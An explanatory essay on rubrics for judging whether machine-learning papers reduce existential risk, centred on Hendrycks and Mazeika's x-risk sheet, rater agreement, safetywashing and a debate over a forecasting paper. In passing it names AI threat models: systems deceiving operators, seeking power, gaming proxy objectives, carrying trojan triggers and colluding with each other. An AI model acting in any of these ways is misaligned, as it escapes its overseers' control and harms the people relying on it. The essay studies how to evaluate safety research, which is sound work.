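# Rubrics for Judging Whether Machine-Learning Papers Reduce Existential Risk

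## What a rubric for existential relevance has to judge

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging a piece of work, like a teacher's marking scheme for essays. In recent years, researchers and funders who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have written rubrics for papers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. These rubrics are meant for judging whether a paper makes an AI catastrophe less likely, although nobody has witnessed one. Authors can apply them to their own work, reviewers to submissions, funders to applications, and researchers to projects they are considering.

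### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition excludes global disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. A permanent dictatorship could meet the definition even if humanity survived. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered only human extinction, because they saw survival as a concrete outcome whose importance most people accept. Most rubrics use the usual sense, which covers both extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

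A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not be permanent, but the thresholds for that harm vary widely. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. But for an AI catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive, the median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progress stays slow and 5% if it is rapid by 2030. A paper that would help a great deal with the smaller kind of event might do nothing about the larger, so two judges using different thresholds can disagree about a paper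 even if they agree on every fact in it.

Nobody can directly observe a paper's effect on either risk. No existential catastrophe has happened, and when a smaller disaster does not happen, there is no record of which paper prevented it. Forecasts do not solve this problem. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues against relying on them partly because there is no reference class, a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. We cannot use track records to decide which group to believe. The essay gives the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives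 a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. The essay objects to using these forecasts in government policy, but allows that they may help private decision-makers. Forecasts are, if anything, less useful for judging a single paper, whose effect on the probability would presumably be tiny compared with the gap between those two medians.

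### The chain from a paper to a lower risk

A judge can't observe the final outcome, so they have to reason about the steps that lead to it. Research planners call these steps a theory of change. Suppose a paper presents a deception detector, a tool that flags when a language model (a system trained to produce text) produces a statement that its internal workings represent as false. The paper lowers the risk of catastrophe only if five things are true.

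First, the result has to be true. The detector must work on the models tested, and for the reason given in the paper. Ordinary peer review is meant to check this much.

A paper's result must also carry over to more advanced systems. Researchers can experiment only on the models they have, but the danger may come from later models that differ in kind. Critch and Krueger point out that a safety technique that works now but fails on more powerful systems could do harm later by creating a false sense of security.

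Developers then have to adopt the detector. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that the people who direct future projects will weigh a safety feature's benefits against its drawbacks, including any loss in performance, so research that reduces those drawbacks makes adoption more likely. They also think timing matters. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about three quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and they expect decision-makers in a crisis to use whatever methods are already available.

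Even a detector that everyone uses reduces the risk only if it blocks some path to catastrophe. To assess that, a judge needs a threat model, an account of how AI would cause the catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several, including systems that deceive their operators, systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and people who use AI as a weapon. The imaginary detector is relevant to deception but useless against a terrorist with an obedient model.

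Finally, the detector must not be something that would have been developed anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it, so it is close to zero if another laboratory was about to publish the same idea. General progress can also make a contribution redundant. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike those it was trained on. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to detect anomalies better. A method that improves detection only by raising accuracy therefore makes the model no safer than it would have become without it.

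Small differences of opinion about each step compound over a chain like this. Suppose one judge gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A second judge who gives each step 50% arrives at about 3%. The results differ by a factor of about ten, though neither judge's estimate is unreasonable for any single step.

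Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves raise a serious objection to judging papers this way. Engineers who study accidents in complex systems have largely given up looking for one root cause, because failures come from many factors that interact and feed back on one another. Requiring a direct link between a paper and a particular failure would exclude work that acts diffusely, for instance by improving the habits of the people who build AI or by making safety research more rewarding. A dataset that draws hundreds of researchers into studying deception might do more good than any one detector. The objection seems right, but once diffuse influence counts, researchers can claim it for almost any paper. Perhaps the best a rubric can do is to count indirect routes and apply the same questions to them: who would change their behaviour because of the dataset, and would they have changed it anyway?

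### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

General capabilities are a model's broad competence at tasks such as reasoning, prediction and planning. Much work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as one example.

Suppose researchers want a language model to make fewer false statements, and they count the falsehoods in its answers to a list of factual questions. They could lower the count by training the model to admit when it does not know an answer, which would make it more candid without making it more capable. Training a larger model on more text would also lower the count, because the model would know more, but it might be no more candid than before. The count alone does not show which of these happened. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore split truthfulness into accuracy, honesty and calibration (the match between a model's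 confidence and how often it is right), and they advise researchers whose aim is safety to work on honesty and calibration.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid mistakes that a less intelligent one would make, but it may also do more damage if someone misdirects it or if it pursues the wrong goal, so the net effect on risk is unclear. They call a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work a capabilities externality. They ask researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how much a piece of work improves safety compared with how much it improves general capabilities, and they recommend measuring both. Some researchers answer that certain safety problems can only be studied in highly capable models, so safety researchers must advance capabilities too. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that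 the rest of the field is already doing so and that plenty of neglected safety problems remain. That is a good reply to researchers who can wait for other people's models, but it helps less where the safety benefit and the capability gain are the same change. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is safer if the chatbot knows more pharmacology.

This ambiguity allows safetywashing, the practice of presenting work as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or mainly advances capabilities. Safetywashing need not involve bad faith, since an author may sincerely aim to reduce existential risk and be wrong about the effect. It is just as possible for work to reduce existential risk without being presented that way. Critch and Krueger observe that most work potentially relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, and that authors tend to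 explain the work in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. Many of the 29 research directions they examined seemed likely to attract researchers for reasons unrelated to extinction. A judge who relies on a paper's introduction will therefore pass some papers for their vocabulary and overlook relevant ones that never mention catastrophe.

### Whether judges agree, and whether they are right

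Reliability is the degree to which different judges, or one judge at different times, give the same verdict. Validity is the degree to which the verdict tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is a change in risk. Verdicts can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Judges who passed every paper containing the word "alignment" would always agree, but they would be measuring word choice instead of risk. Reliability is still worth having, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on the same paper, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can also measure reliability, but they can't measure validity because nobody can observe the change in risk.

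The obvious measure is the share of papers on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater tossed a weighted coin that came up "relevant" as often as that rater actually gives that verdict.

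Suppose two raters judge 200 papers. Each calls 90% of them relevant, and the two agree on 85%.

| | Rater B: relevant | Rater B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: relevant | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Rater A: not relevant | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two coins weighted to land on "relevant" 90% of the time would both come up "relevant" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "not relevant" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The raters disagree on 15% of the papers, while the coins would disagree on 18%. Of the 35 papers that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5. If each rater had called half the papers relevant and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

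A real case from veterinary medicine has nearly the same figures. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They conclude that kappas are hard to compare between studies with different mixes of verdicts, and they warn that the cut-offs for calling a value "fair" or "good" are somewhat arbitrary. They also recommend looking at agreement on each verdict separately, which for the dogs was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". For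 a rubric, agreement on "no" matters more, because a rubric is of little use if its users cannot agree on which papers fail.

### Goodhart's law and the users of rubrics

A rubric that did well on both counts could still stop working once people had a reason to care about the result. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point when they warn that a better score on a safety metric does not necessarily mean more safety. For example, if a funder uses a rubric that favours applications with a threat model, applicants will include one. The paragraph takes them an hour to write, and its presence will then mostly show that they have read the call for applications.

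The strength of this pressure depends on who uses the rubric and for what. A researcher using it privately to choose between two projects has little to gain from a flattering answer. An author who must publish the answers has more to gain, and an applicant whose salary depends on them has a great deal. Users also start at different points in the chain. Reviewers have results and can check whether they are true, whereas funders and people choosing projects must judge work that does not exist yet.

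Existing attempts differ mainly in what they take as evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet, a questionnaire authors fill in about their own paper, relies on argument, as do the impact statements some machine-learning conferences have required. Other researchers have tested statistically whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Some have scored whole research areas by importance, neglectedness (how little effort a problem already receives) and tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). Others have tried to work out what would have happened without a particular line of work. Training on human feedback is the most disputed case. Funders write their criteria into calls for proposals, and a few analysts estimate the value of research numerically. Language models have recently begun to do the rating, which makes it more useful to know how far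 human experts agree.

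## The x-risk sheet and its fifteen questions

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the x-risk sheet in 2022 as an appendix to their guide for machine-learning researchers. Seven of its fifteen questions require a written answer, and the other eight are checkboxes. Most of the questions come from two arguments in the guide, about how research can reduce a risk and how it can accidentally increase one.

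### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The guide starts from a formula used in risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The multiplication sign means only that the three interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant, whose owner could use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from any town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). They sort safety research the same way. Alignment research, which is meant to give AI systems safer goals, reduces the hazard. Monitoring research reduces exposure, because operators who notice a problem early can act before it grows. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by making systems better able to withstand attacks and unusual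 situations.

A judge can use the formula to see where a paper might reduce risk, but not by how much. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version that divides by people's ability to cope with an accident. If humanity lost control of a very powerful AI, that ability might be zero, and they conclude that the risk is infinite. Taken literally, this makes every existential risk infinite, so a judge could not use the formula to rank one paper above another.

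Hendrycks and Mazeika have a more useful measure for gradual progress, the "nines of reliability". An event with success probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, humanity would survive for about 100 years on average, and one more nine would raise that to about 1,000. On this view, a paper can be very valuable without making AI completely safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika are wary of theoretical research that aims at perfect safety, partly because the people doing it get so little feedback from experiments.

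Because they reject single root causes, they also count indirect effects. The main one is safety culture, or how the people who build a system regard safety. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers it the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Other indirect factors include the cost of safety features, the staff and computing power available to safety teams, and whether a field rewards safety work that doesn't improve performance. Competition matters because it tempts companies to neglect safety. Better monitoring tools can reduce alarm fatigue, in which operators get so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

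The argument for counting such factors is that safety engineers have found them important in many other industries, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from instead. This is a good reason to think safety culture matters in AI laboratories too, but it is little evidence that any particular machine-learning paper improves that culture.

### Weighing safety against capability

The guide's second argument is about the balance between safety and capabilities. Suppose researchers produce two improved versions of model A, called B and C. Model B does better than A on a safety metric and equally well on general capabilities. Model C does better on both. Model B improves safety, but it is hard to say whether C does, because greater capability can make a model either safer or more dangerous.

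Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and how much it changes a metric that tends to correlate with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari game scores. Researchers who report both can show that they have improved the balance between safety and capability, and more cautious researchers can look for methods that leave capability roughly unchanged. This advice assumes that the two metrics measure different things. Researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, have since tested that assumption by correlating benchmarks.

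Besides the objection that some safety problems require highly capable models, Hendrycks and Mazeika consider two others. Some research teams believe that their motives are the purest, so they must race to build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think putting more resources into safety might reduce the risk further.

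The other objection is that safety work makes people feel safe and so leads companies to deploy models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort, often lacking even a safety research team, and that the field should guard against a false sense of security in the future. This answer mostly postpones the problem, and it gets weaker as companies take safety more seriously, because a working safety tool could make a cautious company confident enough to release a model.

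### What authors have to answer

Questions 1 to 8 cover a paper's long-term impact on advanced AI. In question 1, authors outline how their work reduces existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors also anticipate objections or explain what would change their minds. Question 2 covers the hazards, vulnerabilities or ways of failing that the work addresses directly, and question 3 covers its indirect effects. The guide lists more than twenty possible answers to question 2, from AI weapons to systems that spread copies of themselves, and more than thirty to question 3. The lists remind authors of effects they might have overlooked, but also make it easy to find something to claim.

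In question 4, authors describe a future in which their research direction could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. If they can't think of one, they describe a future in which the research would be very beneficial in some other way. This is meant to distinguish research that might prevent a catastrophe from research that is merely useful. But the test doesn't quite match the definition of existential risk, since it might exclude research that could prevent a permanent dictatorship and would include research that could prevent a disaster that killed a million people.

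Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In question 9, authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the simplest way is to argue that the work improves safety without appreciably affecting capabilities. Question 10 is headed "red teaming", a term for attacking one's own plans to find their weak points. Authors must describe a way their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Hendrycks and Mazeika included this question to press authors to identify drawbacks themselves. In question 15, authors can add clarifications and doubts.

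The remaining eight questions are the boxes. A tick always counts against the paper.

| Box | What a tick means | Reason for the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, do not come from leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on the exact training settings | Plausible ideas are common in deep learning, so an untested one has a low expected value |
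| 6. Problem difficulty | It is implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than humans | A future human-level AI could make the work redundant |
| 7. Human unreliability | The approach depends strongly on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability | Methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise, and people make mistakes |
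| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach costs a lot of intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness | Companies may refuse to use it unless regulations require it |
| 11. General tasks | The work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | It probably has a capabilities externality |
| 12. General goals | The work helps research towards any of 19 listed goals, including prediction, reasoning, efficiency and helpfulness | It probably has a capabilities externality |
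| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In humans, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | Improving the skill may amount to improving general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Safety improves along with, or because of, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI | Safety researchers already have plenty to work on without advancing capabilities |

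A tick in box 8 or box 12 counts against a paper. Box 8 is for methods that make a model much less capable, and box 12 is for methods that make it more capable, so the papers that do best leave capabilities unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe Box 6 as the question about counterfactual impact. If humans already do a task about as well as possible, an AI with human abilities will presumably do it that well too, making today's special method unnecessary. Work can also be redundant because another team was about to publish the same idea, but none of the fifteen questions covers that. Authors also don't have to say how neglected their problem is, although the guide scores research areas on neglectedness elsewhere.

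### The sheet for adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five existing papers. The first is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry and colleagues, which addresses a well-known weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier give a completely wrong answer by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Madry and colleagues used adversarial training, in which an attacking program looks for the most damaging change it can make to each training image within a fixed size limit, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly.

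The connection to existential risk is an analogy. Developers can't write down everything people value, so they will probably train powerful AI systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The proxy might be a second network that scores the system's behaviour. A system trained to get high scores may find behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted, much as the attacking program finds pixels that fool a classifier. If the scoring network could resist this kind of search, the system would be more likely to get high scores by doing what people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the size limit for images may be irrelevant to proxies. They expect the method to carry over if researchers find a suitable way to measure how much an input has changed.

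Under direct effects, the sheet lists proxy gaming and related failures. Under indirect effects, it lists adding a layer of defence and improving safety culture, since the paper gave researchers a metric to compete on. The answer to question 4 describes a catastrophe in which an AI with power over many human lives games its objective.

The sheet has two boxes ticked, competitive pressures and problem difficulty. The answer to question 15 explains the first. Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and it is slower and harder to implement, so most deployed image classifiers don't use it. The answer also says that researchers are working to reduce these drawbacks and that the benefits may eventually outweigh them, especially where safety is critical.

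The tick for problem difficulty is not explained. It is probably there because tiny changes to an image rarely fool people, which leaves little room for a machine to do better. Hendrycks notes in a post he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits. But the same post describes adversarial robustness as barely helped by general progress in AI. If that is right, a much more capable system might still be easy to fool, and the work would not be redundant. The tick therefore fits the wording of the question but is misleading about the worry behind it.

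In question 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the loss of accuracy as evidence that the method improves the safety-capabilities balance, since robustness goes up while capability goes down. In box 8 the same loss counts against the method because companies may not accept it. Both judgments are reasonable, but the effect on risk depends on how many developers would accept the loss, and the sheet does not require an estimate of that.

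For the red-teaming question, they mention that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models, but leave boxes 11 and 12 empty because those improvements are not part of this paper and seem unlikely to lead to further gains.

### The other four examples

The second sheet is for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which introduced 25 text-based adventure games. Annotators marked the morality of actions in each game's source code so researchers could measure whether an AI player behaves well. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019) showed that training a network on varied outliers makes it better at spotting unfamiliar kinds of input. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang and colleagues looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, and tried to reconstruct the triggers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021),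 Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad range of simple mathematical environments, an idealised agent's best strategy for most goals involves gaining power and keeping options open.

| Paper | Claimed route to lower risk | Box ticked | Possible harm (question 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jiminy Cricket* | AI agents learn basic human values | Problem difficulty | Faster software for generating text with language models |
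| *Outlier Exposure* | Operators notice misuse or unexpected behaviour sooner | Correlation with general aptitude | Stronger totalitarian regimes |
| *Neural Cleanse* | Engineers find and remove hidden behaviour | Human unreliability | More military trust in AI, and so more AI weapons |
| *Optimal Policies* | Researchers take power-seeking seriously and have a basis for limiting it | Competitive pressures | "N/A" |

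The written answers are often candid. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the Jiminy Cricket games offer few opportunities to seek power, and that research on trojans could be irrelevant if the hidden behaviour of advanced AI turns out to be very different. Still, they left out some serious objections that at least one of them knew about. Hendrycks's post lists criticisms of each research area. One is that detecting a rogue AI is no help if it is already unstoppable. Another is that intelligent systems might collude, so making one robust against another would achieve nothing. A third is that ethics is too unsettled for anyone to leave moral decisions to a machine. He does not necessarily accept these criticisms, but each applies to one of the five papers and none appears on that paper's sheet.

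The boxes are less consistent. For the Jiminy Cricket project, researchers made a popular software library generate text more efficiently. Efficiency is one of the 19 goals in box 12, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the change contributes to capabilities research. They left the box empty because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This is sensible, but it means they ticked the box only for effects they considered large enough, and another judge could easily choose a different threshold.

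It is also unclear whether authors should judge a paper or the whole line of research it belongs to. The power-seeking paper has a tick for competitive pressures because an AI that avoids power may be less useful, like an employee without ambition. But Turner and colleagues proved a theorem, which does not itself reduce any system's performance, so the tick only makes sense if it applies to methods that later researchers might build on the theorem. In the sheet for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika took the narrower view and did not count what other people had done with the technique.

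Box 7 raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it empty for the Jiminy Cricket games, which people created and labelled by hand. That sounds like expert supervision, but they reasoned that the methods do not depend on human reliability once they are running. They ticked the box for *Neural Cleanse*, which needs only a small set of clean examples, and gave no reason. They may have had one, but their template for other authors comes with seven of the eight boxes already ticked, so a reader can't be sure that an unexplained tick is deliberate.

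Box 5 should arguably be ticked on the power-seeking sheet. One of its conditions is that the findings do not come from leading-edge tasks or models, and a theorem about idealised agents clearly meets that condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the theorem's assumptions as weak, but this addresses only the part of the question about assumptions. One could defend the empty box by saying that the question is about proposed solutions, while Turner and colleagues were describing a problem. The sheet contains no comment on this, so a judge would have to work it out alone.

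### Judgment without a score

The sheet has no total and no pass mark, and according to a note at the top, no individual answer settles whether a paper is relevant. This follows from the guide's view that disasters result from many interacting factors, so a paper that fails one test may still help in some other way. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly criticize researchers who dismiss a problem as not neglected enough without considering how important or tractable it is.

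The sheet's own examples show why counting ticks would mislead. Adversarial training has two ticks and each of the other papers has one, so a count would rank it last. Yet it became a standard baseline for later robustness research, and one of its ticks rests on a doubtful assumption about what human-level AI will be able to do. A tick for result fragility might be decisive against one paper and trivial for another. A pass mark would also give authors a target they could reach by interpreting a few questions generously.

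Hendrycks and Mazeika chose the five examples as papers that reduce existential risk and present each one that way, so none could fail. Both co-wrote two of them, *Jiminy Cricket* and *Outlier Exposure*. All five came out before the sheet existed, so filling it in could not have changed the research. The examples usefully illustrate how to answer the questions, but they provide no evidence that the sheet helps anyone recognise a paper that does not reduce risk.

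The guide contains a good candidate for a sixth example. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before its specific task, improves several safety metrics and also makes models more accurate. They published a paper on those safety benefits in 2019. On a plain reading, that paper would get ticks for general tasks, general goals and safety via capabilities. The five published sheets have one tick between them in that whole group of boxes. The boxes can probably identify the clearest cases of safety improving through capability, and an unfavourable sheet for one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own papers would have demonstrated this.

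The "N/A" on the power-seeking sheet is a more avoidable weakness. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the red-teaming question to make authors look for drawbacks, and it is hard to believe that this paper has none. Hendrycks notes elsewhere that current methods for training agents to keep their options open may also make them seek power. A formal definition of power might help someone build such an agent. The danger may well be negligible, but a sentence explaining why would have been more useful to readers than "N/A".

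The entries on indirect effects also lack detail. Four of the five sheets list safety culture as something the paper improves. The explanation for adversarial training is that a new metric helps build a research field, and the explanation for *Neural Cleanse* is that it introduces ideas others could build on. None of the four sheets includes evidence that anyone's attitude to safety changed. Because authors can claim this effect just by writing "safety culture", readers can't tell whether it is large or only hoped for.

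The lack of a verdict also makes reliability hard to measure. If several people filled in the sheet for the same paper, high agreement between them would be weak evidence of reliability. Across the five examples, Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked six of the 40 boxes, or 15%. Two judges ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree on about 75% of boxes, because both would leave most of them empty.

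The sheet does not require the two measurements that the guide recommends. In question 9, authors can just argue that their work improves the balance between safety and capability. None of the five sheets gives a figure for the improvement in safety or the change in capability. Even for adversarial training, where the loss of accuracy is central to the case, readers learn that accuracy falls but not by how much. Asking for both numbers would let readers check the claim in papers with experiments, without imposing a pass mark, though Turner and colleagues' theorem would still need an argument.

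## The first papers with x-risk sheets and the charge of box-ticking

In July 2022, weeks after the sheet came out, Hendrycks recommended it as a remedy for safetywashing. Adam Scholl had just proposed that word in a blog post, modelling it on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look less harmful to the environment than it is. Scholl gave the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on maintaining a small butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements featuring it. Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment as the field attracted more money and attention, and thought it had already begun, citing a new company that planned to train models to use every API in the world (APIs are the interfaces programs use to communicate with each other) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project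 would do more harm than good, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website.

The word "safetywashing" was not entirely new, as one reader remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. In 2024, researchers who tested safety benchmarks used it as the title of their paper.

Hendrycks replied to Scholl that this problem was the reason for x-risk sheets. He wrote that authors who claim a paper reduces existential risk should include one, because they then have to explain their thinking and gather evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. His group now put sheets in its own papers, and he linked to one it had posted the day before.

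A sheet filled in honestly would probably have caught Scholl's example. The general goals listed in box 12 include executing clear instructions and models accessing the internet, so a model trained to operate other software would surely require a tick. But the company made its claim on a website, where nobody could require it to answer the sheet's fifteen questions. Even if every researcher adopted the sheet, it would address safetywashing only in papers.

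### The forecasting paper's sheet

The paper Hendrycks linked to was *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), by Zou, Xiao and eight others, including Hendrycks and Mazeika. They built a benchmark called Autocast from 6,707 questions on public forecasting sites, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range missile by a certain date. A language model reads news articles published while a question was open and predicts the answer. The largest model that read one fixed set of articles had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 8% for the combined forecasts of the sites' human users. A second design, which read the news day by day and was also trained on the human forecasts, reduced the error to 17%.

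The connection to extinction isn't obvious, and in the sheet Zou and colleagues make it through politics. They argue that better forecasts could settle factual questions that influence leaders' decisions, and so help humanity cope while AI rapidly changes society. Legislatures, regulators and company managers might eventually use such tools. Better decisions would make conflict less likely, and conflict would speed up the development of AI weapons. Their answer to question 4, about preventing a sudden loss of life, is a single sentence about leaders avoiding moments that could start a large-scale conflict.

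They are more critical of the work's effect on capabilities. They tick two boxes, general goals and safety via capabilities, that Hendrycks and Mazeika left empty on all five example sheets. In answer to the red-teaming question, they quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called prediction "the essence of intelligence". They say the relation between forecasting and general capabilities is unclear, and hope researchers can avoid the problem by engineering specialised forecasting systems. They would suggest that safety researchers stop working on forecasting if even specialised systems turn out to advance capabilities.

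That is a real commitment, although they don't specify how large a gain in capabilities would trigger it or who would measure the gain. While the question was still open, the ML Safety Newsletter advertised a competition based on Autocast, with $625,000 in prizes for forecasting with AI.

Much of the last and longest answer, for clarifications and doubts, is a case against relying on forecasts. Forecasters have shown that they can refine probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%. Zou and colleagues think noticing dangers that nobody is asking about would be far more valuable, because people may implicitly give such a danger a probability of one in ten million when there is a case for one in ten. They also cite the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote that nobody knew how to design a tournament to test forecasts below 1%. Forecasts can also do harm. A leader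 who hears that a disaster has a 3% chance may act as if it won't happen, or may put off a cheap precaution while waiting for a better forecast.

These doubts weaken the answer to question 4. A particular dispute usually has a low chance of starting a large war, so the scenario meant to show the stakes falls mostly in the range of probabilities where forecasting has the least evidence to support it. Someone who read only the first four answers would get a stronger case for the paper than its authors make.

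The empty box for human unreliability (box 7) is also open to challenge. Zou and colleagues explain that human forecasts are technically unnecessary because a model can learn from how the questions turned out, yet they credit human forecasts with helping to reduce the calibration error from 40% to 17%. The empty box is defensible because the question is about strong dependence, but a reviewer could reasonably ask how well the second design performs without the human forecasts.

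### The objection and the reply

Another reader of Scholl's post thought the forecasting sheet illustrated the problem it was meant to solve. The idea of such sheets reminded the critic of the safety questionnaires that students had to complete before running experiments in psychology classes. Most students ran the experiments they had already planned, then hurriedly adjusted their answers before the deadline to get faculty approval. The critic quoted the forecasting paper's sentence about helping political leaders and objected that, at that level of abstraction, one can find a scenario in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, whether or not it really does. The critic expected that if sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would increase safetywashing.

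For example, a paper that improves machine translation could help diplomats understand one another, which would lower the risk of a conflict that accelerates the development of AI weapons. This story is about as plausible as the one for forecasting, and it would fit questions 3 and 4 just as well. The boxes separate the two papers slightly better. Translation would get the same two ticks as forecasting and a third in box 11, because capabilities researchers have worked on it for decades.

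The critic also had relevant experience, having worked full-time for about two years on a platform where leading forecasters answered questions about AI. The critic stopped after concluding that the work didn't really matter for alignment. That conclusion deserves some weight, since people rarely want to think this about their own work. But the critic gave no reasons in the exchange, and the platform relied on human forecasters, while Zou and colleagues study using AI to forecast world events. Their claim is also about institutions, not alignment, so forecasting could do what they hope even if it is useless for alignment.

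Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied, noting that Hendrycks had not reviewed the comment. This colleague agreed that people would exploit safety questionnaires, but thought they were much more likely to exploit vagueness, blog posts and social influence. The colleague argued that without a sheet, the forecasting paper would still have come out and its authors would still have told funders it was relevant to safety, perhaps in different words for different listeners, but the critic would have had nothing in writing to attack. The colleague also saw a trend of papers mostly about capabilities being described as safety papers. With a sheet, their authors would have to admit this or make a contorted argument that others could refute. And because the questions are the same for everyone, critics could challenge specific answers instead of whatever points the authors chose to mention.

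The colleague would be a bit worried if every conference included x-risk sheets, but much less worried if only papers that claimed to be about AI safety, or whose authors wanted safety funding, had to have one.

This last point is a good answer to the worry about pressure, at least for papers that already claim to be about safety. If only those papers need a sheet, other researchers don't have to invent a connection to safety. The answer works less well for funding, because a researcher who needs a grant has a reason to start talking about safety.

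The forecasting paper also supports the colleague on capabilities. It ticks two unfavourable boxes and describes a result that would make its authors advise against their own line of research. The critic quoted only the overview and discussed none of this. Still, a compulsory question doesn't guarantee a useful answer, as the "N/A" on the power-seeking sheet shows.

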